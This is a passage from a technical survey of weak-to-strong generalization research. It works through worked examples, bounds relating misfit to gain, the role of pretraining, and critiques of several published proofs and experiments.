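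However, the proof models the group feature as a single bell curve whose center moves with the minority share, while the paper's setup has two separate groups. If we redo the calculation with two groups and a student whose features carry no group information, the student's error at b = 0.1 is about 1.3 and the supervisor's is 3.1. The mismatch still makes the student worse than it would be at b = 0.4, but no longer worse than its supervisor. The student can still do worse than its supervisor on the majority group alone. With a = 0.05 and b = 0.5, the student's error there is about 3.8 and the supervisor's is 2.4, because the student averages in the supervisor's poor predictions for the minority.

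### Tests with ten pairs of models

The experiments do not depend on this calculation. Liu and colleagues formed ten pairs from five pretrained image models and trained only a classifier on top of each model's features. In four datasets, a misleading cue usually appears with the label. The cue is the background in three of them and gender in BFFHQ, where the task is to judge age.

They kept the supervisor's training data the same and increased the minority share of the unlabeled data. The table shows in how many of the ten pairs the student's accuracy gain over its supervisor on balanced test data changed as the theory predicts.

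| Dataset | Minority share in the imbalanced data | Balanced supervisor: gain rose | Imbalanced supervisor: gain fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 5% | 10 | 7 |
| BFFHQ | 0.5% | 10 | 8 |
| BG-COCO | 5% | 9 | 8 |
| ImageNet-9 | 0% | 7 | 9 |

The last column shows that balanced data usually made the student worse if the supervisor had learned from imbalanced data. This is surprising because balanced data is the usual remedy for a misleading cue. When the supervisor's and student's data were equally imbalanced, the average gain was positive in all four cases.

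Liu and colleagues propose training the student a second time on the inputs where its predictions are most confident, using a loss that gives less weight to pseudolabels the student assigns low probability. When that probability is 1%, one of the settings they tried reduces the example's influence to about 4% of its usual value. This matters because, as *Trust Functions* notes, confidently wrong labels can destabilize training entirely when the data distribution shifts.

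The second round improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons. The mean relative improvement ranged from 4.3% on BFFHQ to 11.7% on ImageNet-9. The method doesn't need to know which group an input belongs to, but the researchers tuned it by trying several settings, apparently using balanced, correctly labeled data.

When the supervisor's training data was imbalanced and the unlabeled data was balanced, most of the benefit came from selecting inputs with confident pseudolabels. Nearly all of these inputs belonged to the majority, so selecting them moved the minority share back toward that of the supervisor's training data, as the theory recommends. But their pseudolabels were also nearly always correct, and cleaner labels alone might explain much of the improvement.

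### Which assumptions make the difference?

The negative results of Somerstep and colleagues concern whether the error goes to zero, while the positive theorems usually concern whether the student beats its supervisor. The quadratic limit on squared loss comes from a positive theory, but it also leaves a nonzero error for any fixed, imperfect supervisor.

The remaining disagreement is about whether training can separate the supervisor's errors from its signal. In the linear model of Somerstep and colleagues, the student can represent the supervisor exactly, and inputs vary equally in every direction. Pulling the student toward the original model therefore weakens the signal and the error by the same proportion. Suppose instead that the supervisor's error along v is spread over directions where inputs have a hundredth of the variance they have in the main directions, with the same total effect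 on the supervisor's predictions. A pull one-tenth as strong as the variance in the main directions then lets the student learn 91% of the signal but only 9% of that error. The student's squared error falls from 0.275 to about 0.06.

A student whose features can't express the supervisor's error would filter it out completely, as in Li and Cai's formula. The expansion theorems rely on correctly labeled neighbors, and the linear model has almost none, because the supervisor is slightly wrong on nearly every input and gives similar inputs similarly wrong labels.

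The choice of error measure matters less here than it did for the quadratic limit, because the supervisor's error is more than shrinkage. The part of the error along v gives roughly a fifth of the supervisor's predictions the wrong sign, and a student that copies the supervisor gets the same ones wrong.

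## Does pre-training lift the limits?

The proof that a student's squared loss can't fall far below the square of its supervisor's loss assumes that training starts from zero. According to Medvedev and colleagues, the limit therefore still applies if the student keeps the pretrained features but trains a new last layer from zero, however good the features are. It doesn't apply if training continues from the pretrained last layer, or if a penalty holds the student close to the pretrained predictor.

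In their example, a Chinese speaker learns to pronounce colleagues' Chinese names from a teacher who doesn't speak Chinese. The student can end up far better than the teacher, but may already have been better before the first lesson.

### Moving the starting point

The limit arises because a student that starts at zero stays inside a ball whose diameter runs from zero to the supervisor's predictions. If the student starts at another predictor and trains with squared loss on fixed features, the diameter runs from that predictor to the supervisor's predictions, and the new ball can contain the correct predictions even if the old one did not.

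For example, we can describe each predictor by two numbers, how much of the truth it contains and how much of an unrelated variable with the same variance. The truth is (1, 0) and the supervisor is (0.5, 0.5), so the supervisor's loss is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5.

| Student's start | Loss at the start | Lowest loss inside the ball |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0.19 |
| (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | 0.20 |

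The last two starts are equally accurate, and neither is better than the supervisor, but their errors relate differently to the supervisor's. The truth lies inside the ball exactly when the average product of the start's error and the supervisor's error is zero or negative. At (0.5, −0.5) the errors are unrelated, so their average product is zero. At (0.3, 0.1) both models underestimate the truth, and the limit is slightly worse than for a student that starts from zero.

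Even when the truth is inside the ball, training may not reach it. To reach it from (0.5, −0.5), the student would have to learn quickly in the direction of its own error and slowly in the direction of the supervisor's. If it learned equally fast in both, it would move straight toward the supervisor, and its loss would never fall below 0.25. So the exception allows a gain but doesn't explain how one happens. Two analyses from May 2026 try to explain what pretraining contributes.

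### A start near the right direction

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a task that is very hard to learn from a random start. Each input is a list of d Gaussian numbers, with the same variance in every direction except one, v, where it is larger. The true value depends only on the input's component z along a hidden direction v*, through a known function such as z³ − 3z. When z has variance 1, this function has no overall linear or quadratic trend, so a student that starts in an unrelated direction gets almost no signal about how to move toward v*.

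The student and the supervisor each consist of a single direction, and the student could copy the supervisor exactly. In d dimensions, the correlation between a model's direction and v* is 1 for a perfect model and about 1/√d for a random one, which is 0.07 when d is 200. Yao and colleagues adapt an earlier theorem to show that if the number of labels is proportional to d, training leaves a randomly initialized student essentially where it started. This happens even with true labels, so any supervisor with a fixed positive correlation does better than the student.

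In this model, pretraining means running principal component analysis on unlabeled inputs to find a direction v. If v is close to v*, the student starts with a useful direction. The analysis finds v only up to sign, so the weak labels determine whether to use v or −v.

The main theorem concerns a region around v* where the correlation is at least τ. At a distance D from v*, the weak labels pull the student toward the truth with a strength of at least

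μD − φ.

Here μ measures how sharply the true loss curves, and φ is the most that the supervisor's errors can distort the gradient. The truth therefore dominates until the student is within φ/μ of it. The theorem assumes that the high-variance direction is detectable and close enough to v*, that φ is small, and that training takes small steps. Then the student's expected squared distance from v* is at most about

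a(2 − 2τ) + (1 − a)(2φ²/μ² + a step-size term),

where a starts at 1 and falls during training. The first part is the squared distance at the edge of the region, and the second is a floor that more training doesn't remove.

For the three functions that Yao and colleagues work out, the guaranteed region extends only 0.6 to 6.1 degrees from v*, whereas a random start is about 90 degrees away. In simulations, the useful region extended to roughly 50 degrees.

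The theorem shows that a student that starts close to the truth stays close, but it does not show that a student can become more accurate than a supervisor that started closer. If the supervisor is outside the region, the student was already closer to the truth before training. If the supervisor is inside, a student pointing in exactly the supervisor's direction fits every weak label, so the labels do not move it. The inequality then implies that φ/μ is at least the supervisor's distance from the truth, so the floor of 2φ²/μ² is at least twice the square of that distance.

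### Starting behind and finishing ahead

The simulations provide better evidence of a gain. In 200 dimensions, with a supervisor whose correlation was 0.5, students that started at 0.7 and 0.9 improved quickly, leveled off, and then slowly declined toward the supervisor's level. A student that started at 0.1 never surpassed the supervisor. But the two students that improved were already better than the supervisor before they received any weak labels.

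In a more informative test in the appendix, the student started at about 0.4, behind its supervisor, and still finished ahead when the learning rate was in a suitable range. When the rate was too high, even students with excellent starts lost that entire advantage.

Two random errors in 200 dimensions are nearly perpendicular. If one direction has a correlation of 0.4 with the true direction and another has 0.5, averaging them and rescaling the result to length 1 gives a correlation of about 0.58. A student moving from its starting direction toward the supervisor's can therefore pass through directions that are better than both, which may be how it surpasses the supervisor.

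### Hundreds of partly trained language models

Yao and colleagues also tested two open language models at successive points in pretraining, using 154 saved versions of Pythia-6.9B and 317 of OLMo-7B. A 1-billion-parameter model from the same family labeled 4,000 examples, judging which of two chatbot answers was more helpful or more harmless. The researchers then trained each saved version on these labels for a single pass.

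The earliest versions did worse than the supervisor. For Pythia, these were roughly the first 15, which cover only about 3% of pretraining because its developers saved versions much more often at the start. Accuracy then rose above the supervisor's and fluctuated around a plateau.

This experiment tests pretrained features more than a pretrained starting point. The researchers froze the pretrained network and trained a new linear layer on top, which is a kind of student the exception doesn't cover. In three of four comparisons, the accuracy of a linear classifier trained on true labels predicted the student's accuracy better than the pretraining loss did, with R² (the share of variation explained) between 0.56 and 0.90, against 0.26 to 0.37 for the loss. In the fourth, the two predicted about equally well. A close match between the classifier's accuracy and the student's is unsurprising,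 since the student is also a linear classifier on the network's internal activations.

Yao and colleagues call pretraining an essential prerequisite for a student to surpass its supervisor, but in an appendix they restrict this claim to large language models. The student in *From Linear to Nonlinear* can surpass its supervisor starting from random weights, but Yao and colleagues chose a function that makes this impossible with the number of labels they allow.

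### A feature that the student has only partly located

Awano and Suzuki (2026), in *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, assume that pretraining supplies less. The task is to learn a reward model. Each question and the chatbot's answer become a list x of d numbers, and the answer's true score is a sum over K tasks:

r*(x) = r₁(θ₁ · x) + … + r_K(θ_K · x).

Each task depends on a single direction θ, its feature. One task might be a specialized safety criterion and the others broader abilities.

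The student is a two-layer network with a separate group of units for each task. Pretraining has narrowed each feature to an s-dimensional subspace, where s is far smaller than d. The student's units for the target task still point in random directions within that subspace. The supervisor is a small network that has learned only the target task, and its units point almost exactly along the target feature.

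The student generates its own inputs, nearly all of them in the target subspace, and the supervisor scores them. Training then limits each score y to a small range and replaces it with y · e^y. In the paper's simulation, the target function is z⁴ − 6z² + 3, which again has no linear or quadratic trend. With the original scores, the pull on a unit toward the feature is proportional to m³, where m is the unit's alignment with the feature. The transformed score contains a y² term, which has a quadratic trend, so the pull becomes proportional to m. A random unit in 128 dimensions has an alignment of about 0.09, and 0.09³ is only 0.0007, so the transformation makes a large difference at the start of training.

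Theorem 1 says that about s^1.5 training steps, ignoring logarithmic factors, bring a constant fraction of the target units to an alignment of 1 − ε. The guarantee holds only if ε is at least of the order of the largest of these:

- the supervisor's average error in its scores,
- the misalignment of the supervisor's units,
- the share of generated inputs that belong to other tasks.

All three must also be below about 1/√s. If they are 2%, 1% and 5%, the floor is on the order of 5%. Inputs more concentrated on the target task would lower it, but a better supervisor would not. Awano and Suzuki describe this floor as the best the student can achieve, but their theorem proves only that the student gets that close, not that it can't get closer.

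Burns and colleagues found that students did better if they first trained on unlabeled text about the task, and the floor may explain why. According to Awano and Suzuki, this training may concentrate the student's inputs on the target subspace. It may also pull units for other tasks toward that subspace, which would make those units easier to disturb.

### Keeping the other features

If a unit that serves another task points mostly outside the target subspace, it barely responds to inputs in that subspace. By Proposition 2, the alignment such a unit can lose is at most on the order of its squared overlap with the target subspace, plus ε and a noise term. The other task must also have more units than the target task, or a smaller weight in the reward.

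Awano and Suzuki compare this with ordinary fine-tuning on true labels, with inputs spread over all directions. In their simulation, the features of the two tasks had a correlation of 0.3, so the other task's units started with an alignment of about 0.3 with the target feature. The target task's own units started at about 0.09. The pull toward the target feature grows with the cube of the alignment, so the other task's units turn toward it first, even though there were eight times as many of them, which weakens the pull on each.

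| Training | Steps | Target task's units | Other task's units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's scores, student's own inputs | 10,000 | Alignment of about 0.95 with the target feature, for units with a suitable start | Kept their own feature |
| True labels, inputs in all directions | 20 million | Still learning | About 0.8 aligned with the target feature |

The inputs and the transformation of the scores differ as well as the labels, so the comparison doesn't show that weak labels are better than true ones. True labels for the same inputs, with the same transformation, should work at least as well. The practical advantage of a weak model over a fixed dataset is that it can score any input the student generates.

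The analysis also covers only the first layer. If the last layer were then trained on the supervisor's scores, its weights for the other tasks would shrink toward zero, because those scores contain no information about those tasks. Awano and Suzuki suggest penalizing changes from the starting weights, which would keep the student near its pretrained predictor, as in the exception described by Medvedev and colleagues.

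### What is left for the supervisor to teach?

In Yao and colleagues' work, the weak labels determine the sign of a direction that pretraining has already found, and then refine that direction. If the student starts at 0.7 and the supervisor is at 0.5, the sign alone is enough for the student to surpass the supervisor, so the supervisor contributes very little. The labels contribute much more when the student starts at 0.4, because its final direction is better than both its starting direction and the supervisor's.

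In Awano and Suzuki's analysis, the labels identify the feature within a subspace that pretraining has already found. In their simulation, the target units' alignment rose from about 0.09 to 0.95, so the student clearly learned from its supervisor. By the paper's formulas, ignoring constants and logarithms, the supervisor needs about 130 million true labels to find the feature, while the student needs about 1,450 of the supervisor's scores.

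However, this student didn't surpass its supervisor on the target task. The published settings appear to give the supervisor's units an alignment of about 0.995. Awano and Suzuki count the student as the better model because it keeps abilities that the specialized supervisor never had. Keeping those abilities matters for a general assistant, but it is different from making fewer errors than the supervisor on the labeled task.

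When pretraining has supplied more of an ability, a student can surpass its supervisor more easily, and less of the result is due to the labels. Comparing the student only with its supervisor can't separate the effect of pretraining from the effect of the labels. Somerstep and colleagues' stricter test comes closer by comparing the student with the original strong model. But a pretrained model may do badly at first only because it hasn't been shown which question to answer or in what form. A fairer baseline would be the same model given a handful of correctly labeled examples. Running that baseline on each saved version of Pythia would show how much of the rise in accuracy came from the 4,000 weak labels.

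## Can the gain be known without true labels?

The misfit is how much a student's predictions still differ from its supervisor's after training on pseudolabels, and researchers can measure it without true labels. In *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024) proved that, under certain conditions, the student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least the misfit.

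### Four films and two possible truths

Suppose a supervisor rates four equally common films, two comedies and two dramas, from 0 to 10. The student knows only a film's genre, so it has to give both comedies one rating and both dramas another. It minimizes its squared disagreement with the supervisor by giving each film the supervisor's average rating for that genre.

| Film | Supervisor | Student | Truth, case A | Truth, case B |
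|---|---|---|---|---|
| First comedy | 5 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Second comedy | 9 | 7 | 6 | 9 |
| First drama | 7 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Second drama | 9 | 8 | 8 | 9 |

The misfit is the average of 4, 4, 1 and 1, which is 2.5. In case A, the supervisor's average squared error is 3 and the student's is 0.5, so the gain equals the misfit. In case B, the misfit is also 2.5, but the supervisor is always right, so the misfit equals the error the student adds.

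The theorem covers case A, where the true rating depends only on genre. It has three conditions:

- The student's class of functions contains the truth.
- The class is convex, meaning that it contains every weighted average of its members. Linear models on fixed features satisfy this.
- The student is the member of the class with the smallest squared disagreement with the supervisor.

Then

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit.

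### Why the error falls by at least the misfit

Write y for the truth, ỹ for the supervisor's predictions and f for the student's. As before, ‖·‖² is an average square over inputs and ⟨·, ·⟩ an average product. Move from f a small share t of the way toward y. By convexity, the new function is still in the class, so it can't be closer to ỹ than f is:

‖f + t(y − f) − ỹ‖² ≥ ‖f − ỹ‖².

Expanding this, dividing by t and letting t shrink to zero gives

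⟨f − ỹ, y − f⟩ ≥ 0.

The supervisor's error is

‖ỹ − y‖² = ‖f − ỹ‖² + ‖f − y‖² + 2⟨f − ỹ, y − f⟩.

The last term is never negative, so the misfit plus the student's error is at most the supervisor's error. Equivalently, the triangle formed by the supervisor, student and truth has an angle of at least 90 degrees at the student.

For a linear student, the angle is exactly 90 degrees and the gain equals the misfit. If the class has a boundary, the angle can be larger, and the gain then exceeds the misfit. For example, if the student in case A can't rate comedies above 6.5, it gives them 6.5, the misfit rises to 2.625, and the gain is 2.875.

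If the misfit is zero, the student has copied its supervisor and gains nothing. This happens whenever the student's function class contains the supervisor's function. The ideal class for this theorem therefore contains the true function but not the supervisor's. The theorem doesn't apply to a student that gains by stopping early, because that student isn't the member of its class closest to the supervisor.

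### When the truth lies outside the class

Charikar and colleagues also allow the best function in the class to have some error ε, which adds a term of order √ε to the bound. This term can be large even when ε is small. If the supervisor's error is 1 and ε is 0.01, then with the constants from their proof, the bound guarantees a gain only when the misfit exceeds 0.40.

In their simulations, a two-layer network supervised an eight-layer one on 100 tasks, and the gain was almost exactly the misfit. When they swapped the two networks, so that the less accurate one learned from the more accurate one, the misfit instead matched the student's loss almost exactly, as in case B. The same thing happened without a swap when pretraining data were scarce, because the eight-layer network then learned worse features than the two-layer one. Someone who assumes that the larger model is better could therefore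 mistake a loss for a gain.

On real data, Charikar and colleagues had students predict three properties of molecules. Their tables support a weaker conclusion than their claim that the misfit accurately describes the gain. In all 24 averages, the student's error exceeded its supposed upper limit, the supervisor's error minus the misfit. The excess was only 0.04 to 0.17 for lipophilicity, but it was 1.1 to 3.4 for solubility, where the limit was negative for four of the eight supervisors.

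The supervisor's error minus the misfit was still useful for ranking students. The student with the smallest value was the best one for two of the three properties. However, measuring the supervisor's error requires true labels, and the same labels could be used to score the students directly.

### From ratings to probabilities

Classifiers usually train on cross-entropy, which penalizes giving the correct label a low probability. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the theorem to all Bregman divergences, a family that includes squared error and the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. KL divergence differs from cross-entropy only by a constant that depends on the task. The proof carries over because Bregman divergences obey a version of the same triangle inequality.

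The KL divergence isn't symmetric. Ordinary training minimizes KL(supervisor‖student), but the theorem requires a student that minimizes KL(student‖supervisor). If the supervisor gives one of two labels a probability of 90% and the student gives it 50%, the first divergence is 0.37 and the second is 0.51.

Convexity is also a problem, because averaging the probabilities from two logistic classifiers doesn't usually give another logistic classifier. Mulgund and Pabbaraju let the student average k such classifiers, which adds an error term of order √(c/k) for c labels. With k = 100, they had GPT-2 supervise three larger models from its family on four text tasks. Larger students had a larger misfit and a lower loss, but the misfit was consistently larger than the gain. The main reason seems to be that the truth lay outside the class, since even students trained on true labels still had considerable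 loss. Misfit and gain matched much better when they were measured against the best of those students instead of the truth. The theorem doesn't guarantee anything about accuracy.

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2026) removed the convexity condition and the requirement that the class contain the truth. Their inequality averages over repeated training of both models and adds an explicit remainder. For squared error, the remainder is twice the root-mean-square distance from the student to the truth, multiplied by the root-mean-square distance from the student to the average of all supervisors that could have produced it. The remainder disappears if the student matches that average, and they prove that this happens in a ridge regression example as the student grows. But if only one supervisor could have produced the student,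 the average is that supervisor, and the result reduces to the basic inequality for square roots, which can't show a gain. The remainder also contains the student's true error, so nobody can compute it from unlabeled data.

### Students that fit their supervisor closely

Even where the misfit doesn't guarantee a gain, it can limit how much the student's loss changes. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, measure each model's loss by its KL divergence from the truth. If D is the average KL(supervisor‖student), their bound is

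|student's loss − supervisor's loss| ≤ C · √D, with C = (√2/γ) · log(1/γ),

where γ is the smallest probability that any model gives to any label. For γ = 0.1, C is about 33. The published proof treats two different auxiliary functions as if they were the same, but a direct argument gives the same bound with a smaller constant, 1/(√2 · γ), or about 7. If D is 0.0001, the student's loss is then within 0.07 of the supervisor's, in either direction. A student that fits its supervisor this closely can't have a much lower loss, but it can't have a much higher one either.

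This limit doesn't apply to accuracy. Suppose half of all reviews are favorable, and the supervisor gives every review a 50% chance of being favorable. The student gives the favorable ones 51% and the others 49%. D is only 0.0002 and the student's loss is 0.02 lower than the supervisor's, but the student classifies every review correctly, while the supervisor is right half the time.

The same example contradicts the paper's second theorem, which concerns calibration. When a calibrated model gives a label a probability of 80%, that label is correct 80% of the time. Calibration error is the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency, summed over the labels, so with two labels it ranges from 0 to 2. According to the theorem, the student's and supervisor's calibration errors differ by at most 2√(1 − e^(−D)), which is 0.03 here. But the supervisor's error is 0 and the student's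 is 0.98, because the student gives only 51% to labels that are always correct. The formula limits the average difference between the two models' predicted probabilities, but not the difference in their calibration errors, because small changes in the probabilities can completely change which inputs are given the same probability.

In experiments on judging which of two chatbot answers is more harmless, students moved toward their supervisors with longer training. Both their accuracy and their calibration error fell, because the small supervisors were less accurate but better calibrated. GPT-2-XL fell below the 90.95% accuracy of its supervisor, the smallest GPT-2. Yao and colleagues conclude that the training objective probably limits the gain. That seems right for a student's loss, but a large disagreement between student and supervisor is not evidence that the student has improved.

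### What the student inherits

*Accuracy Is Not Value*, by Li and Cai, explains what the misfit leaves out. It gives an exact formula for a supervisor's value under squared error when the student's predictions depend linearly on its training labels. That value depends on what remains of the supervisor's errors after the student's learning rule filters them.

A less accurate supervisor can therefore produce a better student. Suppose again that the student knows only genre and that true ratings depend only on genre. One supervisor rates every comedy a point too high and every drama a point too low, so its squared error is 1. Another rates half the films in each genre two points too high and the rest two points too low, so its squared error is 4. The first supervisor's student learns the genre errors and also has an error of 1. The second supervisor's errors cancel within each genre, so its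 student has no error. The most accurate weighted average of the two sets of labels gives the first supervisor 80% of the weight, and a student trained on it has an error of 0.64.

In a simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value was 0.34 when their errors were structured and 0.70 when the errors had no preferred direction. Li and Cai haven't tested how often accuracy and value rank supervisors differently in real systems.

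### Two truths that unlabeled data cannot separate

Let q = ỹ − f be the part of the supervisor's ratings that the student leaves out. For a linear student that minimizes squared disagreement,

gain = misfit − 2 · (average of y · q).

Unlabeled data give the misfit but not the average product of y and q, which measures the truth's projection onto q and is also needed to find the gain. In the film example, this average is 0 in case A and 2.5 in case B, so the gain in case B is 2.5 − 5 = −2.5.

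The formula also shows that a linear student must improve on its supervisor if the misfit is more than four times the error of the best function in the student's class. If that error is 0.01, a misfit above 0.04 is enough, instead of the 0.40 from the more general proof. Checking this condition takes only partial knowledge of the truth, but it does require an upper limit on that error, perhaps from similar tasks with true labels.

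Li and Cai prove that unlabeled data can't settle the matter with an example of two supervisors. Each input consists of three independent coin flips, u, z and v, each +1 or −1. The student can use only u and z. The supervisors predict

- 2u + z + v,
- −2u + z − v,

so their students predict 2u + z and −2u + z. The truth is either u/2 + v or exactly the opposite, −u/2 − v.

| Squared error | Truth u/2 + v | Truth −u/2 − v |
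|---|---|---|
| Supervisor 1 | 3.25 | 11.25 |
| Its student | 4.25 | 8.25 |
| Supervisor 2 | 11.25 | 3.25 |
| Its student | 8.25 | 4.25 |

Supervisor 1's student is worse than its supervisor by 1 under the first truth and better by 3 under the second. The inputs, the supervisors' predictions and the students are identical in both cases, so a procedure without true labels cannot distinguish the two cases. It will therefore get the sign of this gain wrong at least half the time in at least one of them.

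The best mix of the supervisors' labels also changes, with Supervisor 1 getting 5/8 of the weight under the first truth and 3/8 under the second. The best weights depend on a different projection of the truth, onto the difference between the two students, which is a multiple of u. Knowing that the class contains the truth would determine the gain but not the weights. If the truth were either u/2 or −u/2, both students would gain exactly their misfit of 1, but the best weights would be 5/8 and 3/8 in one case and the reverse in the other.

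Agreement among supervisors doesn't reveal the gains without true labels. Fu and colleagues could estimate the accuracy of labeling rules from how often they agreed, provided that the rules' errors were independent. The same approach would require each supervisor's errors to be uncorrelated with the predictions of the other supervisors' students. With at least three supervisors, this would determine the best weights except for one unknown number, the overall scale of the truth, so the gains would remain unknown.

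### What a few clean labels buy

Both missing quantities are averages, so a random sample of true labels can be used to estimate them. To estimate the gain, one multiplies each true label by q, averages the products, and combines that average with the misfit measured on unlabeled data. Suppose the truth is u/2 + v and the labels contain noise of variance 1. Then 80 true labels are enough to estimate supervisor 1's gain of −1 with a standard error of 0.25. Scoring the supervisor and student directly on true labels would require 272 for the same precision, because one would also be using them to estimate quantities that can be measured on unlabeled data.

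More supervisors require more labels, but the number of labels grows slowly. In simulations where the gains and losses were equally large, Li and Cai counted the labels needed to get every sign right 90% of the time. With unrelated supervisors, the count rose from 175 labels for two supervisors to 749 for 256. When all the supervisors left the same question open, 100 to 110 labels were enough regardless of the number of supervisors.

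To choose the weights, n clean labels are enough to bring the student's expected error within

(m − 1) · v₀² / n

of the best mixture's, where m is the number of supervisors and v₀² is a limit on the average squared label at any input. In the coin-flip example with noise, v₀² is 3.25, so 80 labels bring the expected excess below about 0.04. Without labels, it is at least 0.25 in the worse of the two cases. The number of features the student uses doesn't appear in the formula, and no method can improve on this rate in general.

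When there are few clean labels, they are more useful for choosing how to weight the supervisors than for training the student directly. Consider a Gaussian version of the model in which the noise variance is 1, the truth has about 100 effective dimensions, and the best mixture of two supervisors gives a student with an error of 0.1. With 200 clean labels, training on them alone leaves an average error of at least 0.5, while using them to choose the weights gives about 0.106. The advantage ends near 1,000 labels, because better weights can't reduce the error below 0.1, while training on more clean labels can.

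A random sample can also miss rare inputs. If a group makes up 0.1% of the data, 100 random labels have a 90% chance of including none of it, which would leave the supervisors' value on that group unknown. The theory is also untested on language models. It assumes that training on a mixture of labels gives the same mixture of students, which full fine-tuning doesn't guarantee.
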